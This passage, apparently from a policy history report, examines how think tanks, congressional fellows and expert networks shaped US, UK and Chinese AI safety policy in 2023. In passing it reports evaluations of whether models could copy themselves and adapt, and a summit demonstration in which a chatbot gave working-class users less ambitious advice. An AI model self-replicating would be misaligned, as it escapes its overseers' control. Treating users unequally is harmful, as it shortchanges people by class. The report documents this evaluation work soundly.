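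The link between AI and biological weapons is more distinctive. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* calls the order a "broad, sprawling document" that is specific on only a few issues, including biosecurity. RAND was then running an experiment comparing teams planning a biological attack with and without AI. Alstott wrote in his testimony that existing models could already assist such attacks, but he told senators that the experiment was unfinished and that he couldn't discuss interim results. The White House included the biological provisions without waiting for the findings, and commissioned its own studies from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Academies.

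This interest in biology matches RAND's, but Alstott's testimony does not include the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models or the use of the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting rules. RAND could have recommended both privately. If it did, the testimony is a poor guide to RAND's contribution, and Cruz compared the order with the wrong document.

### What testimony six weeks before signature can show

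Alstott testified on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. An order this long, with duties for most of the government, takes months to pass through the agencies and their lawyers, and the president's science adviser had said in August that the White House was speeding up its work on it. Officials very probably had a draft by the time Alstott testified, and anyone at RAND who was advising them could have known what was in it.

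The overlap between Alstott's proposals to senators and the executive order doesn't show who influenced whom. The White House may have already accepted the proposals from him, or he may have known that officials were planning them anyway. He may also have collected measures that people in his field had discussed for years, some of them while he was in government.

He probably wasn't just reciting the draft, because he asked for things the order lacked, including the safe harbour, and left out some of its most specific provisions. He also said that his testimony built on Matheny's earlier appearances before Congress, and cited one of them, so RAND had begun making its case publicly well before September. A close match between the order and RAND's testimony from the spring would be much better evidence of influence than a match with the September list, because officials would have had less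 of a draft for RAND to echo.

### What the closed records could settle

RAND staff advised the White House on the order before Biden signed it, and RAND acknowledges making early recommendations for some provisions. If Politico's account is right, they also supplied written drafts. They had easy access because Matheny had recruited Buchanan, who worked on the order. The Washington Examiner obtained the personnel files on Buchanan's appointment, which contain no drafts of the order.

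It is unclear which clauses RAND was the first to propose, whether officials asked for them, or what officials changed. The lower threshold for biological models would be a good test of RAND's role. If it appears in a RAND memo from the summer and in no earlier government draft, RAND was its source. If a government draft had it first, RAND was helping with a decision officials had already made.

Cruz asked RAND for some of the right evidence. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), he requested a detailed account of RAND's role, the names of staff who had worked on the order, and a list of meetings. He gave RAND two weeks to reply. RAND is a private organisation, so the public can't demand its emails under freedom-of-information law. Biden's presidential records open to public requests in January 2030, but a former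 president can legally keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office.

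## How much did congressional fellows shape the Senate's AI work?

Outside organisations paid fellows to work in the offices of all three senators who helped Majority Leader Chuck Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI in 2023. The fellows' presence is well documented, but evidence that any of them wrote specific legislation is much harder to find, and the Senate passed little on AI that they could have influenced.

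### Why the Senate borrows technical staff

Congress once employed its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports and papers over the next two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Admirers found them balanced and authoritative, while critics said they took too long, were sometimes biased and duplicated other bodies' work. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised smaller government ended its funding, and the office closed on 29 September (Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*). By then it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

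Congress also cut its other sources of advice. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, found that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35 percent of its staff between 1994 and 2015. Only 2 percent of congressional staff have PhDs. The Foundation for American Innovation counted 64 full-time staff in 2015 on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology law, down from 96 in 1979.

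Some of this capacity was returning by 2023. GAO's science and technology team had grown from 49 people in 2019 to 157. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called the team "better than nothing" but did not think it fully replaced OTA. A surviving OTA might have missed the 2023 debate if it was as slow as its critics said. But Germany kept its equivalent, and the German parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

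When congressional staff have no in-house experts, they often ask companies for technical help. Travis Moore, then a House aide, had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill and found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions. He asked a large technology company instead. Doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable", and he later founded TechCongress.

### Three fellowship programmes

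Much of what follows about AAAS and TechCongress comes from *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a second Politico investigation published that December.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 1973 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Funders | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | At first LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman; by 2023 foundations such as Knight and Ford, and no companies | Open Philanthropy at launch, with other donors since |
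| Selection | Scientists and engineers, normally with a PhD | Technologists with a general interest in policy | People who know AI, biotechnology or a similar field |
| Placements | More than 270 in Congress and agencies in 2023 | 24 in Congress planned for 2023 | Congress, agencies and think tanks |

Moore of TechCongress treats it as a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI, whereas Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology. Horizon's fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training before their placements. In 2023, most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that higher pay might attract people who would later refuse a government salary.

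TechCongress also had fellows working on AI in 2023, according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). One worked for John Thune, a senior Republican who was writing AI legislation, and another for John Hickenlooper, a Democrat. These fellows have attracted far less attention than Horizon's, probably because TechCongress had stopped taking company money and had no ties to effective altruism.

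### Who worked on AI for the leading senators

In June 2023, Axios (2023) listed the Democratic staff to watch on AI, and a companion list covered the Republicans. The table combines these lists with the fellows Politico identified that autumn.

| Senator | Permanent aides on the Axios lists | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer | Michael Kuiken, national security adviser; Jon Cardinal, economic policy director | None identified |
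| Martin Heinrich | None | Horizon, AI; AAAS, AI |
| Mike Rounds | Dan Adelstein, national security adviser | Horizon, AI; AAAS, AI |
| Todd Young | Lauren O'Brien, legislative director; Dan Cheever, legislative assistant | Horizon, biosecurity; AAAS, a mathematician |
| Richard Blumenthal | None | Horizon, AI |

The Politico and Axios accounts are compatible, because Politico looked at who paid the fellows and Axios at who would get a bill passed. Politico was right that all three of Schumer's allies had Horizon fellows, but Young's office said his fellow was mostly helping with his work on a national commission on biotechnology.

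The permanent aides Axios named had experience in the Senate rather than in computer science. Kuiken had spent more than 12 years with the Armed Services Committee and more than six with Schumer. Adelstein had advised Rounds since 2015. They knew how to get a bill through the Senate, and a physicist or mathematician on a one-year fellowship could explain the bill's subject matter. Heinrich's spokesperson described a similar arrangement to Politico, saying that the fellow always worked under senior aides. Offices have an obvious reason to say this, and even if it is true, a supervised fellow could still have written a first draft.

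The clearest reports of fellows drafting legislation concern AAAS fellows rather than Horizon's. Axios wrote that Duncan Wright, a mathematician in Young's office, was helping to research policy options and draft legislation. Courtney Gibbons, another mathematician and AAAS fellow, was doing the same for the Senate Homeland Security Committee. AAAS starts one regular class each September, so both had probably arrived before ChatGPT's release. Politico gave no comparable example for Horizon's fellows. Critics of Open Philanthropy hardly mentioned AAAS's fifty-year-old science programme.

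Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI just before joining his office, and Blumenthal was drafting a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley. The fellow may have helped draft the plan, but Blumenthal did not need a fellow to learn of the idea, because Altman had proposed licences at Blumenthal's own hearing in May and Alstott's proposal had reached congressional staff in April.

### The AI fellows whom companies helped to pay

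In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS. Mundie pointed out that the next regular class of AAAS fellows would not start until September 2024, and said that until then Congress would have no specialists advising it on AI. He was exaggerating, since Horizon and TechCongress already had fellows there. Parikh agreed to a special group of AI fellows.

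AAAS recruited the fellows quickly. Its call for applications was circulating among academics by 21 July, with a deadline of 5 August, according to *Urgent*, Ahearn's 2023 message to an anthropologists' mailing list. Six fellows had Senate posts by 5 September, according to the law firm Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), though Bordelon dates the placements to October. They went to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Banking Committee. Some had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google.

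The headline's claim that technology giants funded the fellows is true, but the companies provided a minority of the money. AAAS told Bordelon that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35 percent of the funding for the six fellows, and Google, IBM and OpenAI explained why they had contributed. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon and a "small amount" from Mundie.

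Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. AAAS added that none of the five had paid for its broader fellowship that year. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for the company. But he had asked for money from friends who ran these companies, so the companies could know what kind of programme they were supporting without choosing the fellows.

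Stretton of POGO compared the arrangement to big banks paying the Banking Committee's staff. His conflict-of-interest argument is stronger here than against Horizon, because these companies sold the products that Congress was thinking of regulating. The AAAS cohort also makes it harder to treat the fellowships as one donor's project, because Horizon and the AI companies paid into the same fund.

The six fellows came too late to set the Senate's agenda. Schumer had already announced his plan for AI legislation in June, and Heinrich, Rounds and Young had introduced a bill on AI research in July. But the fellows' programme predated ChatGPT, and AAAS could fill six Senate posts in about two months because offices already knew and trusted it.

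### Nine closed forums

Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported that Young, Rounds and Heinrich agreed to join Schumer's group before Altman's testimony in May, and that the four first met the day after it. Over the summer they held three briefings for senators, one of them classified. The AI Insight Forums followed, from 13 September to 6 December.

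The first of the nine forums was a general opening. The others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, catastrophic risk, and national security. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests, the same total as in Miller's tracker. Two people attended twice, so there were slightly fewer individuals. Of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, 13 came from unions.

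People from the older policy networks attended, but they did not dominate. Of the 38 guests at the last two forums, two came from CSET and two had ties to CNAS, including its co-founder Michèle Flournoy. At the session on catastrophic risk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, sat with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Several guests put the chance of doom at zero. Russell said those guests were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the answer, and he was surprised that the senators had invited them. If the older networks had controlled the guest list, they would probably have invited a more sympathetic group.

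The fellows' documented part in the forums is small. The two Horizon fellows photographed at the opening session worked for Heinrich and Rounds. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. The organisers had invited staff from across the Senate, so attendance is weak evidence of influence. Fellows could have had more effect by suggesting guests or writing the senators' questions, but it is unclear who did either.

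The forums also could not produce a law by themselves. Mintz (2023), another law firm, reported after the opening session that Schumer had acknowledged that committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of AI policy. When the last forum ended, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

### The roadmap and the bills

The four senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. Much of it encourages committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation. Its most specific request is for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, a figure the senators credit to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. This is the clearest sign of the pre-2023 experts' influence on the Senate's work, but any aide could have read the published report, so it is not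 evidence of a fellow's influence.

The roadmap also touches on frontier risk. The senators asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute and for work on AI-assisted biological and chemical threats. They encouraged committees to make more use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and other programmes that bring AI talent into government.

The most plausible case of a fellow's influence is the CREATE AI Act, a July 2023 bill to give academic researchers shared access to computing power and data, which the roadmap endorsed. Heinrich was one of its sponsors, and Max Katz, a member of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, had joined his office in the summer of 2022 to work on technology and energy and support the Senate AI Caucus. Katz was an astrophysicist who had helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers while working at Nvidia, so he was probably among the people in the Senate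 best qualified to advise on such a bill. But Congress had ordered a study of the same idea in 2020, before the fellowship existed, so Katz could have improved the bill without being the source of its main proposal. The bill also had little to do with catastrophic risks, which critics expected Open Philanthropy's fellows to emphasize.

Neither the bill nor the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, part of which the roadmap supported, passed in that Congress. The tracking service LegiPlex shows no progress on the latter after its introduction in October 2023. Blumenthal was still calling his plan with Hawley a "draft framework" at a hearing in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript. Congress did legislate on one subject in the roadmap. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent.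 Its lead sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not in Schumer's group.

Senator Mike Rounds, whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, kept introducing AI bills. His August 2024 package dealt with AI literacy, shipyards, financial services and health care, according to his office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*. None of these is an obvious priority for a foundation worried about human extinction.

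The Senate had more success passing AI laws before the rush. Bloomberg Government credits the AI Caucus, which Heinrich and Rob Portman founded in 2019, with promoting 15 bills that became law by September 2023. These were modest measures on research, deepfakes and government use of AI, and were much easier to pass than a licensing system. Still, more AI specialists in Senate offices clearly did not produce more law. The senators also faced a divided Congress and an approaching election, so the failures do not prove that the fellows' work was poor.

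### What the senators learned

The fellows may have had more effect on what senators knew. TechCongress trains its fellows mostly for informational work, such as writing memos and letters, doing research and preparing hearings. To show new recruits the fellowship "at its peak", TechCongress (2026) invited a 2021 fellow who had worked on algorithmic accountability and a 2022 fellow who had worked on data privacy. Neither effort produced a federal law. Both concerned existing harms that civil-rights researchers said Congress was neglecting, so the fellowships had also been supplying staff to work on those harms.

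Senators do seem to have learned about AI. Capps was surprised by "how well-informed the senators were" and by their questions on explainability, his own field. Young told Bloomberg Government that one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI might help someone create a lethal "superbug". A biosecurity fellow in his office could easily have briefed him on this, but he also sat on the biotechnology commission and had attended the group's briefings. Staff also learned from other sources, such as a three-day course that Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, ran for them in August (Stanford HAI 2023).

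The senators who took AI fellows tended to be interested in AI already. Heinrich is an engineer. Rounds had been the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel since 2017, and Young had co-sponsored an AI bill that year. Their fellows probably made them better informed but did not spark their interest. A fellow has more influence when the senator has not formed a view on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer in 2026 that aides were still coming to him and saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction.

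Most fellows do not stay long enough to build that kind of influence. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to remain in Congress but just under a third could. By the end of 2025, 35 of its more than 130 fellows had become permanent staff. Horizon's fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee also got a permanent job there, after working largely on policy related to the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

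## Did Britain's taskforce and summit rest on old networks or new recruits?

By the time Rishi Sunak announced his AI safety summit in June 2023, a small group of researchers in London, Oxford and Cambridge had spent at least two years pressing the British government to prepare for dangerous AI. Sunak and his ministers gave most of the leading jobs on the taskforce and summit to other people, including two technology investors, a PhD student and a Downing Street official. These appointees then hired and consulted many researchers who had worked on AI safety before ChatGPT was released.

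### What the older groups asked for

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises the government on extreme risks, meaning those that could cause a global catastrophe. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been an adviser in the office of the international development secretary, and its director, Sophie Dannreuther, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Both were also affiliates of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

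In June 2021 Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, gave ministers a list of measures for the next twelve months, several of them with prices. On AI they proposed:

- tracking progress in AI research, for £600,000 a year
- a British version of TechCongress to bring technical experts into government, for £1.5 million a year
- testing the security of AI and computer systems throughout their working lives, for £200,000 a year
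- free computing power for socially useful projects and safety research, for £35 million a year.

*Future Proof* also recommended that Britain keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Hardly any of its proposals would have restricted AI companies. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had already advised the prime minister's office, co-wrote the report. CSER lists ten other authors, including Leung, Anderljung and Whittlestone, who also co-wrote the 2023 frontier paper.

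Three months later, the UK government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021). Most of it is about growth, skills and investment, but ministers also wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose aims conflict with people's. They promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, including examining the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. They also promised to monitor AI progress more closely and to work with national-security staff and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes.

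*Future Proof* had covered progress tracking, expertise in government and research computing, and had stated its aim of influencing the coming strategy. CLTR may well have contributed to the strategy's passages on these subjects, but the documents don't prove it. The two texts share subjects but not wording, and in the strategy's introduction ministers credited the AI Council (an official advisory group) and survey respondents. *Future Proof* also quotes an earlier defence and foreign policy review in which the government had committed to preparing for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats".

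The strategy has a clearer connection to Oxford. Its passage on AGI links to a 2016 magazine article defending concern about existential risk from AI, which Allan Dafoe, later GovAI's founder, wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. So by 2021 officials were already at least citing this network's work.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) remained active through 2022. In February its chief executive published a paper on national resilience with Ord and the head of CSER (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*). CLTR's *Our Work* lists AI policy proposals from September and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI governance, dated 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

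Its most specific work that year was about computing power. The government had asked a panel of experts what computing capacity Britain would need. In *Future of compute review*, evidence dated August, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) argued that the government should manage the risks of AI that depends on large amounts of computing power, as well as pursue the benefits. Whittlestone had moved from Cambridge to lead CLTR's AI policy work, and Shahar Avin worked at CSER. Two of their co-authors, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, worked at Anthropic, so this was another case of think tanks and a company writing together before ChatGPT.

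The panel was not persuaded, and in the year of the summit the older groups were still losing an argument about the subject they knew best. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained that the final review had only a short paragraph on the new risks. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues made their case again in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), this time with two GovAI researchers and one from OpenAI. They wanted companies to report their training runs to the government and perhaps, later, to apply for licences.

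### From the white paper to Bletchley

The March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators and put much of its emphasis on not discouraging investment. By August, senior ministers were raising AI safety in diplomacy. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) attributed this "apparent divergence" to a lack of agreement about what the risks were.

Officials described the change as an addition to the white paper. Six days after the summit, Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told MPs that regulators such as the Information Commissioner would go on handling the harms in their own fields, but that "the gap has been on the safety side" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The taskforce and the summit were meant to fill that gap.

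These were the main people who did the work under Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan:

| Person | Job in 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Donelan's AI policy adviser from April | PhD student who paused his studies |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce from June | Technology investor |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit; vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board | Co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First; chair of the research funding agency ARIA |
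| Jonathan Black | Sunak's other representative | Civil servant on leave at Oxford's school of government |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce | Civil servant who had run Sunak's domestic private office |
| Emran Mian | DSIT director general for digital technologies | Civil servant, earlier in education and housing |

None of the six came from CLTR, CSER or GovAI, but Hogarth and Rajkumar were not new to the subject. Both had helped produce the 2022 State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, which gave safety its own section and defined it as dealing with catastrophic risks from very capable future systems (Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues, 2022). They had therefore been thinking about frontier risk together before ChatGPT came out, though neither held a policy job. This places them between the pre-positioned experts and the newcomers.

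Rajkumar may have been the most influential of them in the early months, when the department had nobody else like him. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on frontier safety. Hogarth was praising a colleague, but Rajkumar did arrive two months before Sunak announced the summit, while Hogarth arrived after the announcement.

Clifford arrived later still, about ten weeks before he spoke to MPs on 8 November. He attributed the hurry to the companies' schedules. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in models in 2024. He also admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

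Demand for a powerful taskforce extended beyond specialists in extreme risks. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with broader interests, wanted the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. It also wanted the AI Council, whose advice had informed the 2021 strategy, dissolved. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and Donelan.

### Whom the taskforce hired

In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its growth in years of experience. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years.

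The growth was real, but counting years of experience overstates it. A few senior academics can add decades of experience without adding many working hours, and Hogarth did not define what counts as experience at the frontier. Staff numbers are easier to interpret. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the taskforce's successor had taken on more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

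The table sorts the people and organisations named in the two 2023 reports by where they came from. Hogarth didn't name most of the researchers, but he listed five places where some of them had worked, which the table also includes.

| Background | Advisory board | Staff and researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Paul Christiano | David Krueger; people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research |
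| AI policy and governance | None | Jade Leung; Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | RAND, Collective Intelligence Project |
| Other AI research | Yoshua Bengio | Yarin Gal; Rajkumar; people from DeepMind and Microsoft | OpenMined |
| Social harms of AI | None | Rumman Chowdhury | None |
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity and commercial AI | None | None | Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific, Advai, Faculty |
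| Government | The head of GCHQ and two national-security officials | Ilott | None |
| Business and medicine | Clifford; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor | Hogarth | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Krueger was a Cambridge academic who worked on general deep learning as well as safety, and Leung could also count as an industry hire, since she came from OpenAI. Bengio had made his name in deep learning, but by 2023 he was also one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophe.

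The technical recruits who were new to government had often worked in AI safety already. Three of the five previous workplaces that Hogarth listed were AI safety organisations, as were four of the eleven partners. He did not say how many people came from each workplace, so the safety researchers could have been a majority or a small group. Safety researchers had much less weight on the advisory board, where national-security officials held three of the seven seats and Christiano held one.

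These organisations were fairly new. The Center for AI Safety dated from 2022 and Apollo Research from 2023, but their people had longer records in the field. Christiano, for example, had worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals.

ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt, so the taskforce could begin with these tests instead of inventing its own. The taskforce also partnered with the RAND team of Jeff Alstott, who was recommending rules for frontier AI to American senators that September.

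The taskforce's recruitment probably favoured people who already worried about AI. Hogarth wrote that the government could not match company salaries but could "compete on mission", and a mission to reduce frontier risk appeals most to people who believe in the risk. On a trip to California, he found that researchers had been telling their contacts to join, and he thanked them as an "emerging international network". The hiring could therefore draw on the existing safety community without anyone steering it that way.

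The taskforce did hire people with other concerns. Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, joined to work on AI's effects on society. Siddarth and Huang came to develop tests for social harms, on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that aims to make technology serve the public good.

### Advice from GovAI and CLTR

CLTR, CSER and GovAI are not among the taskforce's eleven partners, but they had other ways to reach the government. GovAI sent memos, and it also lent staff to DSIT to help carry out policy. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, and Lennart Heim published their views on what the summit should achieve, and GovAI spoke at the event. Ben Clifford, a GovAI research scholar, worked with the government on both the summit and the new institute. It is unclear how many people GovAI lent, or whether they drafted anything that ministers adopted.

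CLTR published its advice in August, in the paper that identified the two directions of British policy. CLTR wrote it with the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and Whittlestone and Avin were co-authors. Janjeva and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into three stages: design and training, first use, and long-term spread through society. They argue that governments should act at the earliest stage where a risk arises. For a general-purpose model, this means setting some rules for the developer, because nobody can list all the later uses in advance.

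A comparison of their requests with what the government had done by mid-November gives a mixed result:

| Request in August 2023 | Position after the summit |
|---|---|
| Assess frontier models before release and monitor them afterwards | Nine companies agreed to government testing before release, with no legal duty |
| Explore licensing, registration and liability | No AI bill in the King's Speech |
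| Use the summit to gather a diverse range of experts, and learn from people AI has already harmed | Civil-society groups attended, but some complained of exclusion |

The testing agreement is the closest match. But the paper can't have been the main source, because Sunak had announced in June that the leading companies would give the taskforce access to their models. Seven of the nine companies were those that had made commitments to the White House in July, and Clifford said the organisers simply started from that list. They added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company.

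The older network's reasoning is easier to find in the case for holding the summit than in the measures the summit produced. Clifford told MPs that new models had surprised their own makers, that nobody could predict what the next ones would be able to do, and that a very broad range of people would have access to them. Anderljung and colleagues had made much the same argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* four months earlier. Clifford could also have picked it up from Hogarth, the advisory board or the companies, who all shared it by the autumn.

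The summit papers support the same conclusion. In October Sunak published a government analysis of AI risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. On the summit's first day the taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, loss of human control, unpredictable progress and harm to society. The first three were central worries in the July paper. Harm to society was much closer to the concerns of the civil-rights researchers. In the demonstration on that topic, a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class.

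At the summit, countries agreed to produce a joint report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair, loosely modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. This result came fairly directly from the taskforce's choice of advisers. Mian told MPs that officials had got to know Bengio through Hogarth's advisory board.

### The criticism and the government's reply

Politico's European edition had already reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over Sunak's plans. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the campaigning group The Citizens, examined the advisers' finances and friendships. It accused the taskforce of being too close to AI companies and, separately, to effective altruism.

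The charge of ties to AI companies rests mainly on Clifford and Bengio. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million from investors who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind. Hassabis later welcomed the summit in the government's press release. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The charge of ties to effective altruism concerns Krueger and Christiano. According to Byline Times, Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director.

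These ties were worth reporting, and the government handled the questions badly. Hogarth had written that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice. However, the article doesn't connect any of the ties to a decision. Its two charges are also hard to reconcile, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to choose Christiano, whose organisation tested models for dangerous abilities.

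The complaint about excluded groups was also raised in Parliament, where the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. He pointed to the published list of civil-society guests, and to events before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the industry body techUK. The guest list is fairly good evidence against the charge of exclusion, but it doesn't show whether the guests could change the agenda. Clifford conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and said that governments still disagreed about how far bias should count as a safety issue.

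Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, found a better test of the government's priorities in public bodies' use of AI. The White House had just published draft rules for federal agencies, which covered AI in policing, immigration and tenant screening. Britain had a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, but it was voluntary and the white paper did not mention it. Clark said that only six reports had come out in over a year. Mian accepted there was more to do on transparency but did not think regulators needed directions like the White House's. Critics who thought present harms were getting less effort had a good case here, though the neglect began before the taskforce existed.

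### Speed, content and staffing

Sunak and his team deserve most of the credit for the speed of Britain's response. In 2021 CLTR had offered a cheap way to bring technical experts into government, and the government had promised to look into its expertise. Yet by June 2023 DSIT had only one frontier researcher, whom Donelan had recruited herself two months earlier. Work sped up when Sunak committed £100 million and released Ilott, a senior member of his own staff, to run the taskforce. Existing safety organisations still helped to meet the November deadline. Mian said that officials had relied on "quite a small set" of outside technical groups rather than trying to do everything themselves.

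The older network had done much of the early thinking about why frontier models needed separate treatment, and by 2023 the companies and Hogarth's circle agreed with most of it. Ministers decided how to act on it and rejected the measures that would have bound companies. Clifford acknowledged that any company could walk away from the testing agreement "tomorrow". Reporting duties and licences, which CLTR and GovAI researchers had suggested that year, would have been much harder to escape.

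The people in charge of the taskforce and summit were mostly investors and civil servants, and Clifford returned to his company the week after the summit. The technical work depended far more on people who had studied AI safety or governance before ChatGPT, and they gained seniority as the taskforce became a permanent institute. Leung, for example, became its chief technology officer.

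## Did expert networks bring China into the 2023 safety talks?

China sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit and joined the declaration on frontier risks, two weeks after President Xi Jinping announced a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide. By then a small group of Chinese scientists and former officials, several of whom advised ministries in Beijing, had spent years discussing AI with British and American researchers. They made the subject more respectable in China and may have supplied some official wording. But Xi's government had its own reasons to want a place at the talks, and it took up few of the scientists' specific requests.

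### The experts and their routes to officials

New policy ideas in China often reach officials through senior academics, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study. Ministries give some of them a regular role on advisory committees. The science ministry formed a 27-member AI committee in November 2017, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. In March 2019 it added a smaller committee to recommend policy on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) names its seven members: five academics and two people from technology companies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing chaired the committee.

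| Person or body | Position before 2023 | Route to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; chair of the ministry's governance committee from 2019 | The committee; advice to the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; committee member from 2019 | The committee; UN expert groups |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain; chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Her career in the foreign ministry and the national legislature |
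| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science | Personal standing; Xi later sent him a public letter of praise |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Chair of the Beijing Academy of AI | The academy, a government-backed research institute |
| Concordia AI | Beijing organisation working on AI safety, led by Brian Tse | Reports and conferences; no official post |

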